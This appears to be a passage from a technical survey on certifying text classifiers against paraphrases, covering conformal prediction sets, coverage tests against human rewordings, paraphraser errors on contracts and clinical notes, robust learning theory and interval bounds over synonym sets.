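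τ may have to be very low for the set to include human rewordings. Garcés Arias and colleagues report an average log-probability of −2.73 per token for human text under one language model. A 20-token sentence would then have a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²⁴, and a set that includes it could have up to 5 × 10²³ members. A paraphraser is conditioned on the original sentence, so it should give rewordings a much higher probability, but even at −1 per token the set could have up to 485 million members. One can still test whether a given sentence belongs to such a set, but listing all the members and checking the classifier on each is unrealistic.

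The truncated support can be calibrated in a similar way. *Conformal Nucleus Sampling* (2023) adjusts p so that the truncated set contains the next word of held-out text at a chosen rate, but acknowledges that the words of a text are neither independent nor exchangeable. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors* (Ulmer, Zerva and Martins, 2024) uses a version of conformal theory that does not require exchangeability and still bounds the coverage of each token. Neither result by itself guarantees that truncation keeps every word of a sentence.

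Guarantees for single tokens also give a weaker guarantee for the whole sequence. Deutschmann, Alberts and Rodríguez Martínez (2023), in *Conformal Autoregressive Generation*, calibrate a separate threshold for each step of a search and prove that the correct sequence remains after L steps with probability at least (1 − α)ᴸ. A 99% guarantee at each step becomes 82% over 20 steps. Scoring whole rewordings avoids this. For each held-out rewording, one finds the smallest p at which all its tokens are kept, and takes a quantile of those values across sentences.

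### An average over sentences

The conformal guarantee holds on average over sentences, not for each one. If half of the sentences are short and half are long, coverage of 99% on the short ones and 81% on the long ones meets a target of 90%. An unnormalised threshold makes this imbalance likely. Quach and colleagues state that their guarantees need not hold for a particular type of input. With enough held-out pairs, a user can calibrate τ separately for each range of lengths, but the guarantee is still an average within each range.

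It also concerns one rewording drawn at random from the same source as the held-out pairs. An adversary may choose the rewording, and will prefer an unusual one that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose a sentence has 20 rewordings and each has a 90% chance of being in the set. If these events were independent, all 20 would be in the set only 12% of the time.

Even without an adversary, rewording can break exchangeability. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) studies prediction sets of answers to multiple-choice questions when users reword the test questions but the calibration questions keep their original wording. The method combines scores over several paraphrases of each question. The proof that coverage holds assumes that paraphrases of a paraphrase follow the same distribution as paraphrases of the original.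 The cycles that Wang and colleagues found in repeated paraphrasing count against this assumption, since each version resembled the one two rounds earlier more than the one just before it. Xin and colleagues still measured coverage close to the target in most cases, so violating the assumption need not do much harm in practice.

### Sets built from samples

Nobody can check every string against a threshold, so Quach and colleagues calibrate a sampling procedure. It draws outputs one at a time, discards those that are too improbable or too similar to earlier ones, and stops when a confidence score for the set is high enough. They tune these three thresholds on held-out data so that, for a chosen share of new prompts, the final set contains at least one acceptable output. They tested the method on radiology reports, news summaries and trivia questions, with at most 20 samples per prompt.

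For robustness, the set should contain whichever rewording a user types, whereas someone asking a trivia question needs only one acceptable output. If an output counts as acceptable only when it matches the held-out rewording, sampling will rarely succeed. A 20-token rewording with an average log-probability of −0.5 per token has a probability of about 0.00005 of appearing in a given sample, so it takes about 51,000 samples to have a 90% chance of drawing it at least once.

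Several later papers address this limit. *MiRD* (2026) splits the risk of a miss into the chance that sampling produces no acceptable answer and the chance that the selection step removes every acceptable answer that was sampled. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) offers a guarantee only for miss rates above the minimum the samples can support. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) calls the highest achievable coverage the "matchability ceiling".

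Deutschmann and colleagues predicted the products of chemical reactions with beam search, which keeps only a few of the most probable partial outputs at each step. When it kept five, the final candidates included the correct product 64% of the time. A selection step then retained the correct product in 95% of those cases, so total coverage was 61%. No selection threshold could have raised it above 64%.

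### Prompt, temperature, version and access

Any set cut from the model's distribution depends on how one runs the model. Asking it to reword a sentence formally gives a different distribution from asking it to reword the sentence simply. Introductory phrases also affect a set defined by a probability threshold τ. If half of the outputs begin with a phrase such as "Here is a rewording:", each rewording without such a phrase has about half the probability it would otherwise have, and some will fall below τ.

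The temperature T sharpens or flattens the distribution by raising each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps both tokens at T = 1, but only the more probable one at T = 0.5 if the software applies the temperature first. Top-k sampling keeps the same tokens at that position at both temperatures, since their ranking does not change.

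Software defaults can truncate the distribution without the user's knowledge. Quach and colleagues sampled their radiology reports with the default settings of a common library, which included k = 50, p = 1 and T = 1. A user who looked only at p and T might mistake this for plain sampling. A description of the set should therefore give the prompt, temperature, truncation and exact model version, and state whether p(y | x) refers to probabilities before or after truncation. An update to the model can change all the probabilities, which invalidates the calibration of τ. If the provider withdraws the old version, nobody can test which sentences an earlier certificate covered unless someone saved the list of members.

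Some of these methods are unavailable if a provider returns text without probabilities, but a user can still recover a small threshold set by plain sampling. At τ = 0.01, the set has at most 100 members, and the chance that 1,000 samples miss a particular one is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. The chance of missing any of them is therefore below 0.5%. The sample will also contain outputs below the threshold, and the user can only estimate which ones these are from how often they appear. At τ = e⁻¹⁰, the same assurance takes about 340,000 samples. Calibrating τ on human rewordings is harder still, because most of them may never appear in the samples, leaving the user no estimate of their probabilities.

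## How can one measure whether a learned set covers real rewordings?

A learned set of rewordings can miss wordings that people actually use, and it can contain sentences for which the original's label is no longer correct. A good score on one of these errors can hide the other. The set of all strings misses nothing, and the set containing only the original sentence has no wrong members. Averaging the two error rates doesn't show which error is large. If a set misses 2% of real rewordings and 18% of its members have the wrong label, the average is 10%, and it is the same if the two figures are swapped. But the first set requires the classifier to give many wrong answers, while the second leaves 18% of real rewordings outside any certificate.

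The same two errors arise when language models play the part of users to test an AI assistant. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, sorted real and simulated conversations into 500 types of user behaviour. Let P(c) and Q(c) be the shares of real and simulated conversations of type c. They computed

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) log(P(c)/Q(c)),

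which is large when simulated users lack common human behaviours, and KL(Q‖P), which is large when they behave in ways that people rarely do. For coding conversations, the best of 24 simulators scored about 0.26 in both directions. Two groups of real users scored 0.025 against each other. A test of rewordings needs a human baseline of this kind too, because one group's wordings of a sentence will never include all of another group's.

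### A test on held-out sentences

For images, Wong and Kolter searched the latent ball for the output nearest to each held-out picture and averaged the pixel errors. A similar test for text starts by setting aside whole sentences, each with all its known rewordings. If the generator trained on nine rewordings of a question, finding the tenth in its set is weak evidence that it covers rewordings of new questions. The tester must also choose the radius or probability threshold using other data, because otherwise they could enlarge the set until it contained the test cases.

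For each held-out rewording x̃, the tester searches S(x) for the member closest in wording and judges whether the two match. Suppose x is "Is it safe to take these painkillers with a glass of wine?" and a user types "can i have wine w these painkillers". The member "Can I have wine with these painkillers?" should count as a match, since it differs only in spelling and punctuation. "Can I have water with these painkillers?" should not count, even though only one more word differs, because replacing "wine" with "water" changes the meaning. A match requires the same meaning as well as a small edit distance, and an unchanged copy of x should not count.

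People also need to label sentences drawn from the set, as a separate test of how many members change the original label. If 300 members drawn uniformly at random from a set of 3.5 billion strings all keep the label, the share that change it is probably below 1%, but that could still be nearly 35 million strings.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the set misses a share p of real rewordings. The chance that 300 independent test cases include no miss is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives

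p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

If all 300 cases are in the set, the miss rate is at most about 1% with 95% confidence. For n cases without a miss, the bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. One miss in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and three misses raise it to about 2.6%.

Rewordings of one sentence are not independent cases. If 30 sentences have ten rewordings each, and the learned set contains either all ten rewordings of a sentence or none of them, the test has only 30 independent results and the bound is 9.5%. Drawing one rewording per sentence avoids this dependence.

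Because an adversary can choose the rewording, the tester should also bound the share of sentences for which the set misses at least one rewording. The same formula works if the tester counts whole sentences and treats each such sentence as a failure. All these bounds assume that future sentences come from the same source as the test sentences.

### When the search finds nothing

The model's token probabilities determine whether x̃ belongs to a threshold set or a truncated support, so neither requires a search. For a latent ball, the search can start from the encoder's code for x̃, as it does on images. Gradient steps can then raise log p(x̃ | z, x), which changes smoothly with z even though the decoded sentence does not. Finding a z in the ball that decodes to x̃ proves membership, but a failed search does not rule it out, because the steps may have missed a small region that decodes to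 x̃ or stopped at a local maximum.

The share of rewordings that a search finds is a lower bound on coverage, because the search can miss sentences that are in the set. An incomplete search for wrong members, by contrast, makes the set look cleaner than it is. To test the search, one can decode random points in the ball and then search for the resulting sentences without using their latent vectors. If the search recovers only 70% of these sentences, many of the apparent misses among real rewordings may be search failures. Recovering all of them would be encouraging, but real rewordings may lie in smaller regions that random points rarely reach.

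### The judge's errors

Judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is error-prone. In *PARAPHRASUS*, Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024) had a semantics expert and a student judge 338 pairs of very similar sentences. The two judges disagreed on 56 pairs (17%) and could not settle 13 of those by discussion. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.63, where 1 is perfect. The pairs were deliberately hard, but a tester who compares rewordings with their nearest matches will meet many pairs like them.

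Michail and colleagues also tested a small language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, as a judge. They asked it whether two sentences were "paraphrases", "semantically equivalent" or "expressing the same content". The last column of the table shows the coverage one would measure with such a judge for a set whose true coverage of rewordings is 99%, if the judge's error rates carried over.

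| Wording of the question | Different pairs accepted | True paraphrases rejected | Reported coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 9.3% | 11.8% | 87% |
| Semantically equivalent | 1.2% | 41.0% | 58% |
| Expressing the same content | 1.6% | 36.4% | 63% |

Some rejections may be correct, because the paraphrases include noisy pairs of original and simplified texts. On a cleaner group of pairs, the rejection rates were 9.0%, 34.7% and 35.3%, so the wording still affects the rate. Larger models may well judge better, but a tester still has to measure the judge's errors before trusting a bound of 1%.

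A classifier trained on one paraphrase collection can fail on another. One trained on PAWS, the collection of near-identical sentence pairs, had a 15% error rate on similar pairs. In another collection, however, it accepted as paraphrases 47% of the pairs that people had rated as clearly different in meaning.

Wrong acceptances also accumulate during a search. A tester might show the judge 20 candidates for each rewording and count the rewording as covered if the judge accepts any of them. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of bad candidates and its errors are independent, this test will wrongly count about 18% of the rewordings that the set misses as covered.

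### Boxes around embedded rewordings

Casadio and colleagues make the most detailed attempt to measure both errors for verified text classifiers. They generate changed versions of a sentence and embed them and the original as vectors. After rotating the coordinates to get a tighter fit, they enclose the vectors in a box bounded by the smallest and largest value in each coordinate. With two coordinates, a sentence at (0.2, 0.5) and rewordings at (0.4, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.6) give a box from 0.1 to 0.4 in the first coordinate and from 0.3 to 0.6 in the second. A verifier then tries to prove that the classifier gives every vector in the box the same label.

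The box works as a perturbation set containing every sentence whose embedding falls inside. Membership is easy to test, since one only has to embed a sentence and compare its coordinates with the limits. Listing the members is the hard part, because nobody can turn an arbitrary vector back into a sentence. Casadio and colleagues define three measures:

- Verifiability is the share of boxes for which the proof succeeds.
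- Generalisability is the share of a target collection of sentences whose embeddings lie in at least one box.
- Embedding error is the share of boxes that contain at least one known sentence of another class.

The data are 3,400 questions that ask a chatbot whether it is human and 989 medical queries. The classifier is a small network that receives 30 numbers per sentence. The table compares boxes around changed versions of sentences with cubes that extend a fixed distance ε from each original sentence in every coordinate. Polyjuice is a language model that writes variants of a sentence. All the proofs here come from the ERAN verifier.

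| Data and boxes | Verifiability | Generalisability |
|---|---|---|
| Robot questions, cubes with ε = 0.005 | 88.7% | 2.0% |
| Robot questions, cubes with ε = 0.05 | 0% | 38.5% |
| Robot questions, boxes around word-level changes | 1.8% | 47.7% |
| Medical queries, cubes with ε = 0.005 | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Medical queries, cubes with ε = 0.05 | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Medical queries, boxes around Polyjuice variants | 50.1% | 28.7% |

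The smallest cubes are easy to verify but nearly useless, since for medical queries they contain only 10 of 11,209 target sentences. The boxes around changed versions do better than the larger cubes on both verifiability and coverage of target sentences. For robot questions, these boxes and the larger cubes have almost the same volume, so the boxes' advantage must come from their shape. A more exact verifier, Marabou, raised verifiability to 11.7% for the robot boxes and 61.6% for the medical ones. Adversarial training inside such boxes raised these figures to 45.1% and 82.2%.

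However, the 47.7% measures coverage of mechanical edits, not of real rewordings. The target sentences for the robot questions came from eleven such edits, such as swapping two letters, repeating a word or changing a verb's tense. Six of these are the word-level edits used to make the boxes. The figure also counts sentences in every box, verified or not.

A later experiment adds rewordings by Vicuna, a chatbot model, to the mechanical edits, with up to 16 changed versions per sentence. Generalisability here counts only verified boxes. The boxes in the "filtered" rows leave out versions whose embeddings are too different from the original sentence's. These results use Marabou and the smallest of three embedding models, which did best.

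| Data and training | Verifiability | Generalisability | Embedding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions, ordinary | 2.6% | 2.9% | 0.03% |
| Robot questions, adversarial | 15.9% | 19.0% | 0.03% |
| Robot questions, adversarial, filtered | 21.9% | 21.7% | 0.09% |
| Medical queries, ordinary | 58.7% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Medical queries, adversarial | 70.6% | 70.1% | 0% |
| Medical queries, adversarial, filtered | 73.5% | 70.6% | 0% |

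Verifiability and generalisability are nearly equal in every row, as one would expect if the target sentences were the same ones that define the boxes, since each box is built to contain the sentences that define it. There are 15,530 medical target sentences, exactly as many as the changed versions generated for the boxes before filtering, which is consistent with this explanation. If so, generalisability here largely repeats verifiability and does not measure coverage of new rewordings.

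New rewordings could do much worse. Suppose a box encloses 17 points and an 18th comes from the same source. In any one coordinate, the new point falls outside the range only if it is the smallest or largest of the 18, so it falls inside with probability 16/18. If the 30 coordinates were independent, it would be inside the whole box with probability

(16/18)³⁰ ≈ 0.03.

Real coordinates are not fully independent, and mechanical edits sometimes repeat exactly, so the true share may be much higher. Embedding a new batch of rewordings would determine it.

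The embedding errors are small. The highest, 0.09%, is 3 boxes out of 3,400, or about 0.4% of the boxes that the verifier proved. But the measure detects only sentences from the data's other class and changed versions of them, so it misses rewordings of robot questions that are no longer robot questions. For example, Vicuna's version of "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" asks only whether someone enjoys conversation, yet it counts as a correct member. If it lies in a verified box, the classifier provably treats it as a question about being human.

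Such failures were common. Two annotators checked 50 of Vicuna's rewordings from the robot data. One judged that 20% had the wrong label, and the other 24%. In one case, "does that make you a computer or an actual human?" had become "does that make it a machine or a person". Both annotators rated the meaning as very similar but the label as changed. They agreed poorly on labels overall, so the percentages are rough. Still, if each of five rewordings had an independent 20% chance of having the wrong label, 67% of the boxes would contain at least one such rewording.

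### Do people and models reword alike?

A language model can produce more varied rewordings than people do and still miss many that people write. Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2023), in *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification*, repeated a crowdsourcing study with ChatGPT in place of the workers. ChatGPT and the workers reworded the same 30 sentences about personal finance. The workers' 5,649 distinct rewordings used 946 different words, and ChatGPT's 5,170 used 1,218. ChatGPT's sentence structures also varied more. One of the researchers checked all of ChatGPT's rewordings and found that every one kept the meaning.

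In a study by Cegin and colleagues, ChatGPT avoided slang and ungrammatical forms, and about 5% of its rewordings were oddly formal, such as "At what moment do the bank employees arrive to commence their workday?" A set could contain thousands of such sentences and still lack "what time u open". The study measured diversity, so its results don't show what share of the crowd workers' rewordings ChatGPT missed.

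Search queries provide a closer comparison. Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026), in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, used 10,835 queries that 263 people had written for 100 topics, and generated 77,004 more with eight language models. In most conditions, the models worked from the same short stories as the people, each about what someone wanted to find out. For a story about a friend worried about mad cow disease, one model's query included "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", a term that appeared in neither the story nor the human queries.

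Ma and colleagues separate unusual terms that a few people used from terms that nobody used but that appear in relevant documents. The second kind made up 7.4% of the models' non-generic concepts and occurred in 97 of the 100 topics, although human checkers confirmed only 68% of a sample, even by a relaxed standard. A learned set should cover the rare human terms, but the models' technical terms add rewordings that few users would type, and they may narrow the question.

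This comparison measures what models add but does not show which human queries they miss. *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) reports that models can reproduce human query variants only "to a limited extent". The data would suit a coverage test well because it has about 108 human queries per topic, and the people who wrote them started from a story, so they had no original sentence to copy. Each query would still need checking, because two people can take different questions from the same story.

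Comparing simulated conversations with real ones shows which wordings models are likely to miss. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 15.3% of human messages were short, compared with 1.0% of those GPT-4o wrote as a simulated customer. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) describes real customers as more direct and emotional than simulated ones. Newer models do not necessarily write more like people. In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, Kendro and Maloney (2025) compared four ChatGPT models with 240 people and found that the newer models differed more from human writers in their use of vocabulary. The texts in that study were not paraphrases, so it is only indirect evidence about rewording.

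### Testing a model on its own rewordings

If a generator is trained on one model's rewordings and tested on rewordings from the same model, high coverage shows that the generator has learned how that model rewords text. Covering all 300 of 300 test rewordings then bounds the miss rate at 1% only for that model's rewordings.

A test that uses a model's rewordings is probably easier than one that uses human rewordings. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) reports that a LLaMA model's rephrasings were far more predictable to a language model than the original texts. A threshold set is therefore more likely to include a model's rewordings than a person's.

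Testing with a different model helps somewhat. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) found that language models were best at recognising machine-paraphrased text that they had written themselves, which suggests that each model paraphrases in its own way. But Mehri and colleagues found that most of their simulators behaved alike while differing greatly from real users, so a second model may miss the same human wordings as the first. Combining simulators with complementary behaviour came closer to real users, so test cases from several dissimilar models are better than cases from one. The judge should also be independent of the model that writes the rewordings, because a model that mistakenly changes a question's meaning may also accept the result.

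Rewordings written by people are the only direct check, but they have become harder to collect. Cegin and colleagues note that some crowd workers had already begun to use language models to do their tasks in 2023. Messages that users typed for their own purposes are a safer source if someone checks which ones mean the same thing, and the tester should leave the spelling mistakes in.

Evaluations should report coverage of human and model-made rewordings separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set covers 99% of wordings that resemble a model's and 40% of all others, and that 70% of users write like the model. A test on model-made rewordings would show 99% coverage, but the set would cover only about 81% of what users type (0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 40%).

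## What happens on inputs unlike the paraphraser's training data?

A paraphraser computes S(x) from x, so the threat model varies between sentences. A norm ball of radius 8/255 has the same shape around every image, but the shape of a learned set depends on the networks and on x. Training fits those networks to paired data, so if the inputs were Quora questions, the objective did not directly constrain the networks' output for a contract clause. The same is true of a language model with a fixed probability threshold, and of random rewordings used as noise, whose distribution also depends on the input.

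### Copying and inventing

A paraphraser trained on few contracts may return the clause "The Supplier shall deliver the Goods within 30 days of the Order Date" unchanged. S(x) then contains only the original clause. As with posterior collapse, a classifier that decides whether a clause obliges someone to act then needs only to label the original correctly to receive a certificate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier labels 85% of a set of clauses correctly, and that 50% get a certificate over sets from a paraphraser trained on contracts. Now replace that paraphraser with one trained on everyday questions, which copies 80% of the clauses and produces equally demanding sets for the rest. If the clauses it copies are typical, certified accuracy rises to

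0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 50% = 78%.

The classifier is the same as before, so a lawyer who rewords the clauses will run into exactly the same errors.

A paraphraser can also change the meaning of a sentence. If it changes "shall deliver" to "may deliver", the obligation disappears. It might also replace "Order Date" with "purchase date". *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a benchmark of discrepancies in contracts, lists the interchangeable use of undefined terms as a cause of conflicting obligations, so this replacement could matter in a contract even though it looks harmless in everyday English. Including such altered sentences in the perturbation set usually lowers certified accuracy, because a good classifier changes its answer when "shall" becomes "may", unless adversarial training over the same sets has taught it the wrong label.

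### New corruptions and new scenes

The image experiments show some transfer to new cases, but only within the kind of image the generator was trained on. Wong and Kolter report 89.9% for three unseen corruptions, but this is the classifier's ordinary accuracy and doesn't measure whether the learned set contained those corruptions. The new corruptions were also similar to the old ones, since Wong and Kolter chose one from each of the blur, weather and digital categories they had trained on.

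The lighting experiment is better evidence about the sets themselves, because its error of 0.006 after a search was measured on held-out scenes. But those scenes came from the same collection as the training scenes. A test comparable to the contract example would give the CIFAR10 generator an X-ray and measure how close its outputs come to a real motion-blurred copy of it.

### Rewording clinical notes

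Paraphrasers can lose or add information when they rewrite specialised text. In *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration*, Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked small language models to rephrase hospital notes without changing the medical information, then counted medical terms in 300 rewritten notes. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters kept 51% of the original terms and added 59 new ones for every 100 in the original. Some of these changes only swap synonyms, so the researchers also counted concepts, treating equivalent expressions as the same. The model still kept only 56% of the concepts and added 29 per 100.

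One of their examples starts from an invented note about a man with pneumonia who goes home with an antibiotic, a painkiller and an inhaler. The plain rewording keeps the antibiotic but omits the inhaler and adds supplemental oxygen. A classifier that predicts whether a patient needs an inhaler at home would no longer have the evidence for the label.

*Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* splits notes into single factual claims and uses another language model to check them in both directions. The sample was small, so the percentages are rough. "Chunks" are pieces of about 150 words, each rephrased separately.

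| Model and notes | New claims that the original supports | Original claims that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, all sampled notes | 90% | 59% |
| Llama, long notes | 90% | 31% |
| Llama, long notes in chunks | 87% | 79% |
| Mistral, all sampled notes | 97% | 81% |
| Mistral, long notes | 96% | 72% |
| Mistral, long notes in chunks | 94% | 78% |

Most errors are omissions, so the original implies the rewording but not the reverse. Copying is not the main problem, because a model that copied its input would have kept nearly every claim. Repeated rephrasing makes diagnosis coding steadily worse, starting in the first round, when the F1 score for assigning about 8,000 possible codes fell by 4 to 10%. Predictions of death in hospital, readmission and billing group stayed about as accurate as with the original notes.

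It is less clear that unfamiliarity causes these losses. Length explains part of them, since splitting long notes into chunks raised the share of claims that Llama preserved from 31% to 79%. Cho and colleagues also tried BioMistral, a model trained on biomedical text, and it kept fewer terms (40%) and added more (78 per 100) than the general model. Meaning can shift in ordinary prose too. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares revisions of the same essays by people and by GPT-5 mini. The model's revisions moved the essays' embeddings further than people's revisions did, even when it was told to make minimal edits.

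However, *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024) reports that synonym substitution, back-translation and models trained on general paraphrase collections all "performed very poorly" on long scientific texts. It suggests specialised vocabulary and a lack of paraphrase pairs from the field as likely reasons, but gives no figures for the failure. Isolating the effect of the domain would require running the same paraphraser on everyday and clinical texts of equal length and scoring both the same way. The clinical studies used only clinical notes and mostly small models, so their error rates may not apply to law, code or the largest current models.

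### Learning without knowing the set

If S(x) is unreliable on new inputs, one alternative is to train without a description of it. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) uses a perfect attack oracle instead. Given a classifier and a labelled example, the oracle either returns a member of the perturbation set that the classifier gets wrong or confirms that there is none.

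They prove that a class of classifiers is robustly learnable with this access, whatever the perturbation set, if and only if it is online learnable. A class is online learnable if some learner makes at most a fixed number of mistakes on any sequence of examples that a member of the class labels correctly. The smallest such number, L, is the Littlestone dimension of the class.

Their simplest algorithm assumes that some classifier in the class withstands every allowed change. The learner queries the oracle about each training example, updates its classifier on any failure the oracle returns, and stops after a full pass without failures. Each failure counts as a mistake, so the learner makes at most L updates, and m training examples require on the order of mL queries.

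A class of N classifiers has an L of at most log₂ N, so a learner choosing among 1,024 classifiers needs at most ten updates. For networks with 100 million parameters of 16 bits each, the bound is 1.6 billion. Some very simple classes have infinite L. For example, if each classifier answers "yes" below some real number t, an opponent can always pick a new number between the highest known "yes" and the lowest known "no" and make the learner wrong again.

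Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect oracle is generally intractable. For rewordings, it would have to confirm that nobody can phrase a sentence in a way that fools the classifier. They also study two weaker forms of access:

- With an imperfect attacker, such as a particular search program, the guarantee covers only future attacks by the same attacker, provided that it doesn't adapt.
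- With a live attacker, the learner receives the correct label after each attack and updates its classifier. If some classifier in the class is fully robust, an optimal learner suffers at most L successful attacks in total.

Training against one paraphraser is like training against the imperfect attacker, and it doesn't show how well the classifier handles sentences that people reword themselves. A company that corrects its classifier whenever a user reports a misread question comes closer to training against the live attacker.

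### Choosing among candidate sets

Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, assume the learner knows more, namely a possibly infinite list of candidate threat models that includes the true one. Their first results concern candidates that can be ordered from smaller to larger. Latent balls of different radii under one generator qualify, since the ball of radius 3 lies inside the ball of radius 5.

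For ordered candidates, ordinary labelled examples are enough if some classifier in the class is fully robust under the true threat model and the class has a finite VC dimension. Finite VC dimension is the standard condition for learning from random examples, and even the "yes below t" classifiers meet it. The learner's basic step is to find the largest candidate under which some classifier makes no error on the training data. Some classifier also makes no error under the true threat model, so the candidate the learner picks is at least as large as the true one.

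When a fully robust classifier may not exist, examples alone are no longer enough to find the best classifier. Lechner and colleagues prove this with three abstract points, which contract clauses can illustrate. Suppose a quarter of clauses say "30 business days", the rest say "30 calendar days", and the classifier must identify the kind of day. If only the business clauses may be shortened to "30 days", because those contracts define "day" that way, the classifier should answer "business" for the short form and will make no errors. If both kinds may be shortened, "calendar" is the better answer, and the classifier fails on a quarter of the clauses. The training data contain only the long forms, so a learner can't tell from them which case applies, but it can with a perfect attack oracle.

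Even that oracle can fail when the size of the perturbation set varies across the input space, as it would for a paraphraser that rewords questions freely but copies contracts. In the paper's example, the inputs are numbers, and the correct label is "yes" at −3 and "no" at 3. The adversary may move the point at −3 by up to a and the point at 3 by up to b. If a + b = 6, only a threshold at −3 + a separates the two ranges, and no finite number of queries is guaranteed to find it.

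Lechner and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the classifier abstain. Abstaining counts as an error on an original input but not on a changed one. The learner trains one classifier for the largest a that the data allow with b = 0, and another for the largest b with a = 0. It predicts a label only where the two agree. In the example, it predicts labels at −3 and 3 and abstains almost everywhere between them.

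The proof extends to any known number of regions, again assuming that some classifier is fully robust. The bound on the number of training examples grows with roughly the sixth power of the number of regions, so going from two regions to ten multiplies it by more than 12,000. The definition of success is also lenient for text, because a classifier that abstained on every rewording would satisfy it, even though most of what users type is a rewording of some test sentence.

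### Safeguards

Reporting the size of S(x) is the remedy for collapsed and empty sets, and it would also help identify the copying paraphraser, since 80% of its sets have one member. Size alone is not enough, because a hundred members may differ only in punctuation. A report should also give, for each domain, the typical edit distance from the original and the results of a coverage test on human rewordings.

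A user can also decline to certify unfamiliar inputs. One rule would refuse a certificate when a language model fitted to the paraphraser's training inputs assigns x a lower probability than it assigns 99% of them. Another would refuse when S(x) has too few members. If refusals count as uncertified, refusing the copied clauses lowers certified accuracy in the contract example from 78% to 10%. A minimum size won't exclude inputs for which the paraphraser invents content, since invention tends to make S(x) larger. The abstention theorems of Lechner and colleagues don't establish that either rule works, since they concern a classifier that withholds its label and are supported by a proof rather than an experiment.

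A fixed fallback set F(x), such as a list of approved substitutions, would give each input a minimum threat model. Certificates for the same label over S(x) and F(x) together cover the combined set S(x) ∪ F(x). This prevents an empty guarantee if F(x) contains real alternatives, but it doesn't remove the invented members of S(x). The list also has to suit the domain, or its substitutions may also change "Order Date" to "purchase date". The arguments for using a fallback set and for reporting set size rest on reasoning rather than measured results.

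Cho and colleagues tested a safeguard against invention. A small model marks the medical terms in a note, and the prompt tells the paraphraser to preserve their meaning. Let r be the share of critical terms that the small model finds, e the chance that the paraphraser alters a marked term, and p the chance that it alters an unmarked one. The expected share of altered terms is then at most

re + (1 − r)p.

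With r = 0.8, e = 0.1 and p = 0.5, this is 18%, compared with 50% without marking. In the experiment, marking raised the share of terms kept from 51% to 79% and cut additions from 59 to 33 per 100. The same model marked the terms and scored the result, but the gain was also large with a different scoring model, from 43% to 76%. When Cho and colleagues used a general-purpose model to mark the terms, the share kept rose only to 53%, so this safeguard also depends on a domain-specific model.

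## How do learned paraphrase sets compare with hand-written synonym sets?

A synonym set is a perturbation set that people specify by hand. An adversary may only replace words in the input, each with a word from a fixed list for it. Anyone with the lists can tell whether a sentence belongs to the set, and existing methods can certify a classifier over every sentence in the set, even when there are too many to enumerate. But people rarely reword a sentence by only swapping single words, so these certificates don't cover much of what users type.

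### Word lists and interval bounds

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) gave each word up to eight neighbours, chosen as the nearest words in a vector space that other researchers had adjusted to keep opposites apart. At test time, a language model also removes swaps that make the text much less probable. In IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the median review has 10³¹ variants and the maximum is 10²⁷¹. About 33 words with nine options each (the original and eight neighbours) are enough to reach 10³¹.

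Nobody can run a classifier on that many reviews, so Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation. For each word, this method finds the smallest box containing the vectors of all permitted words, then computes the range of values each step of the network can produce from those boxes.

Suppose that in the review "great film", "great" may become "good" and "film" may become "movie". With invented numbers, the word vectors are great = (3, 1), good = (2, 2), film = (0, 1) and movie = (1, 0). The classifier adds the two words' vectors, then adds the coordinates of the sum to get a score.

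| Step | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| "great" or "good" | 2 to 3 | 1 to 2 |
| "film" or "movie" | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Sum of the two words | 2 to 4 | 1 to 3 |

The score therefore lies between 3 and 7. If the classifier answers "positive" for every score above 2, this calculation proves that it answers "positive" for all four reviews. If the cut-off is 4, the proof fails because the range extends down to 3, even though all four reviews score exactly 5. The value 3 comes from combining one coordinate of "good" with the other coordinate of "great", and no word has both.

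Jia and colleagues reduced this slack by training the network on the bounds, which also moves the word vectors so that the boxes fit more tightly. Without a trainable layer to reposition the vectors first, they could certify at most 52.2% of development reviews. Their best network had a certified accuracy of 74.2% on 1,000 test reviews. A search for harmful combinations of swaps lowered its accuracy to 75.0%, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures. A network trained on random swaps scored 35.2% under the same search and had a certified accuracy of 0.3%. Training on the bounds lowered ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81%.

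### Rules for changing strings

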